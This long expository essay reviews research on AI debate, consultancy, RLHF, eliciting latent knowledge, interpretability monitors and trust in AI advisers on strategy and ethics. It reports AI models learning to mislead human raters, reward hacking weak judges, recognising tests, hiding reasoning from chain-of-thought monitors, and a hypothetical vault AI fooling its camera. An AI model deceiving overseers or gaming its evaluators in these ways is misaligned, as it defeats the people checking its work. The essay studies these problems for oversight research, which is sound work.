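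In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and her colleagues had people debate physics questions and ran into the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer, with an error in it that neither side could locate. Honest arguments can be just as long, and an opponent can always insist that they contain a mistake. Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the error, compared with about an 88% chance of finding at least one if 100 steps were wrong.

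Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the error:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely the claims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to Bob's error if she has the direction right, and loses if she has it wrong.
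4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice can no longer win with an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Suppose one of her ten claims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that the argument fails because exactly one claim is false, and give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and she gains little. If she hides a flaw the same way in the next round, he will be off by about one point.

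To be sure of winning, an honest Alice must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and her argument must be *stable*. This means that if each claim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance *ρ* × *ε* of changing. The fixed number *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and Alice claims that most studies did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so *ρ* is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a *ρ* of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can guarantee that one of them fails. The method saves work over checking everything only if *ρ* is much smaller than the number of claims, so it suits a review of many studies better than a chain of deductions.

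If no stable argument exists, an honest Alice may lose even though she is right. That is the safer way to fail, but it would leave some true answers without support. The guarantees also weaken quickly as debates get longer. With a *ρ* of 4 and five rounds of splitting, the average reward guaranteed to an honest Alice is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1. Training would have to work with a signal that small. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, and for ten claims the formula contains a factor of about a billion. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it, and the current version dates from July 2026.

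### Debate against a single adviser

Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. In the standard version, they assign the adviser a side, so it defends the wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the adviser argues for its own answer. Suppose that answer is right 75% of the time. A judge who always agrees with the adviser then scores 75% in open consultancy but only 50% in the standard version. A method that beats the standard version may therefore still be worse than accepting the adviser's own answer.

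In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with standard consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. They did worse with stronger consultants because they agreed with those consultants more often. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and others tested weak AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters passing on evidence from the hidden story, not from better checking.

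Two later experiments tested people on subjects they knew little about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19 from the AI debaters' arguments alone, because they could not look up the articles the debaters cited. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave each of 507 people two conflicting statements about a little-known development in science or technology. In the basic debate condition, people picked the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

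Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with standard consultancy. The rise is statistically significant, but the debate group began below 50%, so random guessing would also have raised its accuracy. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly a hundred people in each group.

Carro and colleagues raised accuracy on the same debates from 45.8% to 65.3% by having small groups of judges vote and giving more weight to the votes of the more confident members. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges, but only 28% of judges were that confident. A user could act on these confident verdicts and look for another source in the remaining cases.

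Debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also formed panels of three AI judges, told some members to start from a false belief about the topic, and let the panel discuss the debate. When all three were copies of one model, correct judges in the minority gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for incorrect judges in the minority. In panels of different models, incorrect judges in the minority gave up their answer more often than correct ones.

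### Judges who already know the adviser's answer

People who rely on AI usually see its answer before they try to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether this makes them worse judges. In their first experiment, 192 people chatted with a language model about hard two-choice questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who used it were right only 69% of the time. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-turn debate, reached 73%, still no better than the model alone. The arguments did improve their accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong.

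For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on surgery, two branches of law, and Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated how likely they thought each answer was, saw GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

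After about 16 hours of research each, participants with the lists were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%. They could have scored 75% by copying GPT-4. Experts thought only 39% of the points on the lists would help a non-expert find the model's mistakes.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Some of the increase may have been reasonable. Suppose that an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time. Someone who finds nothing against it should then be

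0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 81%

confident. But if the research would expose a wrong answer only 10% of the time, the figure is 77%. One participant who was misled wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". That is good evidence only for someone who would have recognised such information, and a person with no legal training probably would not.

Recchia and colleagues did not test a full debate, but they knew of no published experiment in which any such method had helped human judges more than open consultancy from a leading model. Elasky and colleagues found such an advantage with AI judges, using programming and logic problems with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a copy of the same model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

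| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (may be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (may be chance) |

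The gains are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same.

These pairs differed from the others in that the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just noting that it disagreed. For example, if a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through that input. With only five pairs, this explanation is tentative, but it fits the evidence that explanations help lay users only when they make an answer easier to verify. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further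 rounds of argument made no difference, so a user could copy the method by asking a second model for its single best objection and checking it.

### Training on approval

Companies often train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a chatbot's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The ratings can rise because the answers are right more often or because they are more convincing.

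In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After training, people approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, although the programs were hardly any more likely to be correct. In one version of the story task, people accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. The story model had learned to invent supporting evidence, and the programming model had learned to write faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tend to try.

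Researchers who tried to build on this work found serious problems in its code. According to *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), the software cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The program that predicted ratings was not given the stories. The critics repeated one of the story experiments with the full text and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the stories from the rating program on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to read them.

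The original figures are therefore poor evidence about how ordinary training affects a chatbot. They may still show what happens when a model cannot find the right answer and its rater cannot recognise it, because the model can then earn approval only by sounding right. People who rate answers to very hard questions may sometimes be unable to recognise the right one.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when everyone could see the whole question. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. At first its accuracy rose. Then the model learned which mistakes the judge missed, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

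Training a critic alongside the model kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The critic was rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. A model trained with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked and could not stop training there.

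The critic could also cheat. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting objections to 150 words, which also limits how well a critic can explain a subtle mistake. They think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues this year, the model's accuracy improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

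### Questions without a formal statement

Debate suits some informal questions well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dispute about new code, such as the payment feature that a company released after reading only part of it. A reviewing AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The AI that wrote the code cites the documentation of a library the code uses, and the reviewer replies that the company's servers run a different version. The debaters have narrowed the dispute to a fact that an engineer can look up in a minute, even though nobody has written a formal statement of what the feature should do.

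Many disputes end in a judgment instead, and the theorems assume that the judge gets this last step right. Suppose a judge decides 95% of these final points correctly. If a dishonest debater can steer the argument to any of 20 points, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that she is wrong about at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A debater who knows her weaknesses will steer toward a point she gets wrong. The reliability of debate therefore depends on how often she is wrong about the points a clever opponent would choose, which may be far more often than her average. Carro and colleagues cite recent theoretical work showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the danger. Their own voting results give some support to using several judges.

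Debate also needs reasons that somebody can state. AlphaFold may predict a protein's structure correctly without producing an argument that a biologist could follow step by step, and an experienced forecaster may have a sound hunch about an election but be unable to explain it fully. Two debaters could argue about AlphaFold's record on similar proteins, but the judge already had that evidence.

An opponent can't expose a mistake that both debaters share. Most of these experiments used two copies of the same model, but even models from different companies make many of the same errors. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that an honest debater knows, or can work out, what is true.

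For informal questions, then, IP = PSPACE and the debate theorems give us reason to try these methods, but they don't justify believing a particular verdict. A user needs evidence that judges like her reach the right answer on questions like hers, and do so more often than they would by accepting the adviser's answer. Outperforming the adviser gets harder as advisers improve. Suppose an adviser answers 950 out of 1,000 questions correctly. With a critic's help, a judge rejects 60% of the wrong answers and only 5% of the right ones, which is much better than most people did in these experiments. She rejects 30 wrong answers and about 48 right ones. If she acted on the opposite answer each time she rejected one, she would be wrong on about 68 questions instead of 50. If she sent the roughly 78 rejected answers to an independent expert instead, she could catch 30 of the adviser's 50 errors while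 having the expert check only about 8% of the questions.

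## Advice on strategy and ethics: questions with no answer key

A board of directors asks an AI adviser whether to split its company in two. The adviser recommends the split, the board agrees, and five years later the two new companies are together worth 20% more than the old one. Nobody can tell whether the advice was good, because nobody knows what the undivided company would have been worth. The board also asks whether it would be fair to close a factory that supports a whole town. Waiting won't settle that question either, since people disagree about what would make an answer right.

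The adviser cannot build a track record on questions like these, and a debate between two advisers would end in a judgment the board cannot check. People still want AI advice on these questions in government, business and, increasingly, AI research.

### Why people want such advisers

Some supporters call these systems "AI intellectuals" and imagine asking them which companies should replace their chief executives, or what strategic mistakes Microsoft is making. They point out that respected commentators rely mostly on public information and careful analysis, which AI systems can also use. They add that hardly anyone tests human strategists, so a government that refuses AI advice because nobody can verify it will keep taking unverified advice from people. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that AI advice might be no worse than human advice.

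Lukas Finnveden argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that better advice could help prevent human extinction or an AI takeover. Very few powerful people want either outcome, so Finnveden thinks such disasters would come mainly from mistakes. Finnveden's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if people were going to have well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. AI also makes good judgment easier to study, because researchers can control what information a system has seen and repeat the experiment.

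*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* adds that trustworthy AI advisers would recognise the danger of AI systems building ever more capable successors without control, and would warn against it. But it notes that AI developers have an incentive to train such warnings out of their models. If they did, a government could conclude little from its AI adviser's failure to object.

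The main objection is that nobody could tell a good adviser from a merely persuasive one. In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong explains that wisdom is hard to evaluate because people disagree about what it is, it usually shows only across many situations over long periods, and evaluators bring in assumptions without noticing. Training on people's ratings may therefore teach an adviser only to seem wise. Combining the views of many raters may also produce incoherent advice. Leong's example is that Warren Buffett may be wise about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual growth, but a mixture of their principles could be foolish.

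Leong prefers to train separate models, each imitating a particular person whom the developers consider wise. That replaces the question "Is this wise?" with "Would this person say it?", which testers can check. If the person is alive, testers can ask them. If not, testers can leave some of the person's writings out of the training data and see whether the model predicts them. Leong also expects users to be more careful with several imitations that disagree than with one model that a company has trained to be wise.

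The method lets us check the imitation, but somebody still has to choose whom to imitate, and nobody can score that choice. Leong accepts this and sees an advantage in everyone being able to see the choice. The imitation is also hardest to check where it would be most useful. For example, no withheld letter can show what a statesman who died in 1900 would have thought about AI policy.

### Substitutes for an answer key

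A board could choose its adviser by *proxy questions*, which have answers and seem to require similar skill. For example, it might hire whichever of ten AI systems best forecasts next year's sales. If skill at forecasting and skill at strategy both follow the normal curve, the best of ten forecasters will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean at forecasting but only *r* × 1.54 above it at strategy, where *r* is the correlation between the two skills. That is 1.23 standard deviations if *r* is 0.8, which is better than about 89% of advisers, but 0.31 if *r* is 0.2, which is better than about 62%. The board would need scores for strategic advice to estimate *r*, and it used proxy questions because it had no such scores.

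Finnveden proposes a better use for proxies. Researchers would use forecasts for the next one to 12 months to learn which kinds of argument and which ways of working with AI lead people to the truth, then apply those lessons to questions about the distant future. People should be able to understand these lessons, such as that arguments from analogy tend to mislead. If an incomprehensible 100,000-word prompt improved short-term forecasts, nobody could judge whether it would also improve long-term ones.

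In other experiments, a team would try to make the AI as subtly misleading as possible. If its users accepted terrible forecasts, people should assume that a deceptive adviser could also fool them about long-term outcomes. If users rejected the forecasts, the result would be less informative, because a more capable adviser might mislead people in ways the team had not thought of. None of this helps much in deciding whether closing the factory is fair. A good forecaster can estimate how many workers will find new jobs, but not what the company owes to those who don't.

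*Consistency* tests need no answer key. Suppose an adviser gives a 70% chance that a merger will succeed and, when the board asks on another day, a 40% chance that it will fail. The two numbers should add up to 100% but add up to 110%, so at least one must be off by five percentage points or more, whatever the true chance is. Finnveden suggests checking whether an AI contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences, and whether its manner or sources change when a question touches its developer's interests. A hospital could ask an AI whether to buy its developer's software or a rival's, then swap the names and ask again. If the AI recommends whichever product has the developer's name both times, the hospital has found a bias without knowing which product is better.

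Consistency tests can reveal faults in an AI's advice, but passing them is little evidence that the advice is good. An AI that always puts shareholders ahead of the town would pass, and so would one that always does the opposite.

Supporters also hope that good reasoning on questions people can check will *transfer* to questions they can't. They cite programming, where AI has improved even at parts of the work that are hard to score. A reader commenting on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason for doubt. Current AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn the same thing, and they can get enough in mathematics and coding but not in philosophy or long-term strategy.

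Researchers could test transfer by giving a model feedback on some checkable subjects and measuring its progress on others. It would be encouraging if feedback on law improved the model's medical answers. But the experiment could only include subjects that somebody can check, so the board would have to extrapolate, like a biologist whose protein is unlike any that laboratories have solved. Under Lange's rule, when a question falls outside the area in which a system has proved itself, the user should weigh its answer with the other evidence rather than simply defer to it. Lange thinks this also protects users' expertise, because they have to keep thinking about the question.

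### Eliciting latent knowledge

An adviser's advice may also be worse than its knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault:

1. The system controls the vault's locks and other machinery. For any sequence of actions, one part of it, the *predictor*, predicts what the security camera will show.
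2. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.
3. Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place.
4. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the camera would stop showing the real room. The people watching see only a safe diamond.

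The obvious remedy is for the developers to add a second part, the *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope its answers will stay honest in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For instance, the predictor may not represent "in the vault" and may only track what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the diamond's position and describes it as a place that a person would name. The *human simulator* instead works out from the video and the actions what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

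In the simple cases, people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers. If training uses 10,000 such questions, both get them all right, and the data give no reason to expect training to produce one rather than the other. If people mislabel 100 of the questions, the human simulator repeats their mistakes and still matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,900. Training would then favour the human simulator. But once the thief tampers with the camera, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator reports that it is gone.

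More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that would work even in the worst case, so that safety doesn't depend on people adding sensors faster than a powerful system learns to get around them. They look for this method by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one such proposal, which uses pairs of imagined situations with identical videos. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. This would rule out the pure human simulator, but a reporter could also earn the reward by responding to an irrelevant difference, such as the voltage on a wire.

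*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes another approach, training a language model under evaluators of varying quality and telling the model how good each one is. In use, the model has to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. That could work if the model has learned what better evaluators have in common. But all the evaluators in training have limits, so the data again fit both a model that would tell an ideal evaluator the truth and one that would say what a slightly better human would believe.

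An adviser that behaved like the human simulator would tell the board what a competent director would conclude from the same documents. That advice might be useful, but it would leave out anything the adviser had worked out that a director could not, and such insights were part of the reason the board wanted an AI adviser.

A solution to this problem would make advice honest, but not necessarily right. Christiano and colleagues chose the diamond partly because its location is a plain fact and people understand what it means for a camera to mislead them. If a perfectly honest reporter told the board that closing the factory was fair, the board would learn the adviser's conclusion about fairness, which could still be wrong.

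### Looking inside the adviser

Developers can look for signs of dishonesty in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If the board's adviser writes there that the chairman wants the split and will be pleased to hear it recommended, the board has good reason to discount the recommendation.

Models' written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of how they reach their answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that models now do more of their thinking without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

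Researchers can also study a model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it works on a question. With a simple tool called a linear probe, they compare the average activations for two kinds of text, such as true and false statements, and look for the pattern that separates them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites 2022 work by Collin Burns and colleagues, who found patterns related to truth without using labels showing which statements were true. Such a probe has the same ambiguity as the reporter in the vault. It may have found either what is true or what informed people believe, because the two are nearly the same for statements that people can check.

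More ambitious attempts to map every concept inside a network have disappointed researchers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams produced different maps of the same model, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as detecting lies. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of models had already turned to more practical goals by December 2025.

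A newer method translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description preserved much of the information in the activation.

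Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test, the decoded text indicated that the model had recognised it was being tested. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence of how a model will advise a real board if the model recognises the test. But Dubach also notes that the decoded text can contain false claims and depends on which layer of the network researchers read. And if developers rewarded models for activations that decode into harmless text, the models could learn to produce such activations without becoming harmless.

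In the Anthropic statement of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Such a tool could help even if it made many mistakes. For example, if 50 of 1,000 answers are deceptive, a monitor that flags 80% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones will flag 40 deceptive answers and 95 honest ones. Most of its alarms will be false, but only 10 of the 865 answers it passes will be deceptive, or 1.2%, compared with 5% of all 1,000.

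Researchers would have to measure those rates on known lies, such as lies they had instructed a model to tell, but a model that deceived people for its own reasons might look different internally. The monitor would also pass an adviser that believed its own bad advice.

### An adviser with its own aims

A user who knows an adviser's aims can work out how much to believe, even without looking inside the adviser. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker's aims differ from hers.

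Suppose a minister has to decide what share of a fund to spend on flood defences. The best share from her point of view, *t*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Her adviser knows *t* but wants her to spend a little more, *t* + *b*, where *b* is the adviser's *bias*. If she spends *y*, her loss is (*y* − *t*)² and the adviser's is (*y* − *t* − *b*)². She knows *b* but will never find out what *t* was.

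Exact reports do not work. If she believed whatever number the adviser gave, it would add *b* to the truth. If she allowed for that by subtracting *b*, it would add 2*b*, and so on. But she can believe a vaguer statement, such as whether *t* is below or above some cut-off *c*. If she hears "below", her best choice is the middle of that range, *c*/2, and if she hears "above", it is (1 + *c*)/2. The adviser will answer truthfully only if it has no preference between the two statements when *t* is exactly *c*. Its preferred spending, *c* + *b*, must then lie halfway between her two choices:

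*c* + *b* = ½ × (*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2) = *c*/2 + 1/4

which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

If the bias is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The minister spends 0.15 of the fund when she hears "below 0.3" and 0.65 when she hears "above 0.3". If the true figure is 0.2, the adviser would like her to spend 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the adviser has no reason to lie. If the bias is 0.25 or more, the cut-off falls to zero or below, and she can't believe anything the adviser says about *t*.

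Crawford and Sobel proved that credible advice always takes this form, in which the adviser in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. The smaller the bias, the more intervals it can distinguish. Three intervals require a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083, and a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven. (Nearly forty years later, Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist. The theorem was right, and they corrected the proof.)

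The advice is still worth having at a bias of 0.1. Without advice, the minister would spend half the fund, and her average loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The two-way report reduces her loss to about 0.031. The adviser would also be better off if it could bind itself to tell the truth. Its average loss would be 0.01, the square of its bias, compared with about 0.041 under the two-way report. A developer could try to bind an AI adviser by training it to be honest, but the minister would benefit only if she could tell that the training had worked.

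She is also unlikely to know an AI adviser's bias. If she assumes it has none, she will accept an inflated figure and overspend by 0.1 every time, without learning of the mistake. She could discover a forecaster's exaggeration from past results and correct for it. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* names two likely sources of bias, pressure from the developer and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic adviser leans towards whatever the minister already thinks, so its agreement gives her no more reason for confidence than a follower's agreement gives a guru.

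### AI systems that do alignment research

These problems all arise when AI companies use AI to study *alignment*, which is how to make AI systems do what people intend. AI already does much of the work of building its successors. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a list in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, states that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait at least two weeks after training a model before using it to help train the next one, according to the Vietnamese news report *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới* in An ninh Thủ đô.

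When an AI does alignment research, people can check some of it by running its code, repeating its experiments and measuring whether its new training method makes a model cheat less on a given set of tasks. They cannot yet check whether the method will work on a future system too capable for them to evaluate, although they may have wanted it for such a system. Testers can give a model thousands of short tests in two weeks, but they learn little from the results about how it will handle tasks that take months or situations they did not think of.

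An AI researcher that behaves like the human simulator would write the safety report that its reviewers would find convincing. If it preferred some kinds of successor to others, it would also be biased, like the minister's adviser, and the reviewers would not know by how much.

Finnveden wants more work on eliciting latent knowledge, partly because it would let people use everything an AI knows. But if an AI does that work, people have to trust its results before they have the tool meant to justify that trust. This is like Roxanne checking her fuel gauge by reading the gauge. People can avoid this circularity only if they can test the result themselves or if it comes from a system they already have good reason to trust.

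Some supporters of AI advisers would therefore start with one only somewhat better than the best people, then use each adviser to help judge the next. Small steps are easier to check, but errors can accumulate. If each endorsement has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are all right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Human checks along the way would improve those odds as long as people could still understand the work.

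### Is it wrong to defer on a moral question?

Philosophers disagree about whether the board should accept an adviser's answer about the factory, even if the adviser is right. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys the dispute, which concerns *pure moral testimony*, a moral claim made without reasons, such as a friend's statement that eating meat is wrong. Most people would happily believe the same friend about whether animals feel pain, but many philosophers find it odd to take her word that eating meat is wrong.

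Sarah McGrath thinks theories of ethics have to explain this oddness, and argues that it is a problem for moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts. If there were deep and unobvious moral facts, some people would presumably be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem as normal as deferring to a geographer.

One possible explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify. Hills thinks this cannot fully explain it, because people have just as much reason to doubt their own moral judgment, yet still feel they should decide for themselves. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Robert Hopkins agrees that testimony can supply moral knowledge, but suggests that some other norm makes relying on it improper.

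Hills's own explanation is that people need *moral understanding*, a set of abilities that testimony usually cannot pass on. A director who has only been told that closing the factory without notice is unfair may know that it is unfair without being able to explain why in her own words or work out what to do in a similar case, such as a cut to pensions. People mostly acquire these abilities through practice.

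Understanding also affects the moral value of an action. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who does it only because somebody told him it was right. He does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, so in Hills's view his action lacks moral worth. Robert Howell, in "Google morals, virtue, and the asymmetry of deference", worries about character instead. A person who takes a moral belief from someone else may have none of the feelings and motives that normally go with it.

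*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that there is nothing wrong with moral testimony as such, and that people rely on it whenever they take moral advice. In one of Sliwa's examples, a couple want to ask the groom's parents, who are richer than the bride's, to pay more towards the wedding. They worry that their own interest is skewing their sense of what is fair, so they ask a friend and accept her answer. Other people may also be better at drawing a particular moral distinction, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. In a similar example from Karen Jones, Peter is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it, so he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist.

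Sliwa thinks the cases that make moral testimony look bad each involve some other problem. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is shockingly ignorant, but he should certainly believe the friend's answer. A woman who always asks her mother what to do so that she can blame her later has a bad motive. Another woman, who gives up meat on a friend's word, is relying on one person about something that thoughtful people dispute, and a different friend might have told her the opposite. She would make the same mistake if she trusted one art expert about a painting whose authenticity experts dispute.

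The two sides are closer than they seem. Hills accepts that some people would do better to find a good adviser and do what they are told, so in that paper deference is usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a short reply to Hills, grants that testimony gives knowledge without understanding, but denies that people would understand more if they ignored reliable advice. That seems right, because the director who believes on advice that the closure is unfair can still ask why.

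The board's members may profit from closing the factory, so Sliwa's examples give them a good reason to seek outside advice. But her point about controversy is a reason not to simply accept an AI's answer. Reasonable people disagree about what companies owe to towns. A different model, or the same one trained differently, might have given the opposite answer, and the board has no way of knowing which answer is right.

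An AI adviser will usually give reasons if the board asks for them, so the board need not accept its advice on trust alone. Hills does not object to advice that people assess critically. Sliwa replies that if a person asks for advice because she doubts her own judgment, reconsidering the question herself may only let her bias back in. For the board, that risk is greatest when it looks for flaws only in advice it dislikes.

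Hills's list of abilities suggests a test the board could use. After the directors have discussed the factory with the adviser, somebody could give them a similar case to decide and explain without help. Their answers would show whether they could use the adviser's reasons, but not whether the reasons were good.
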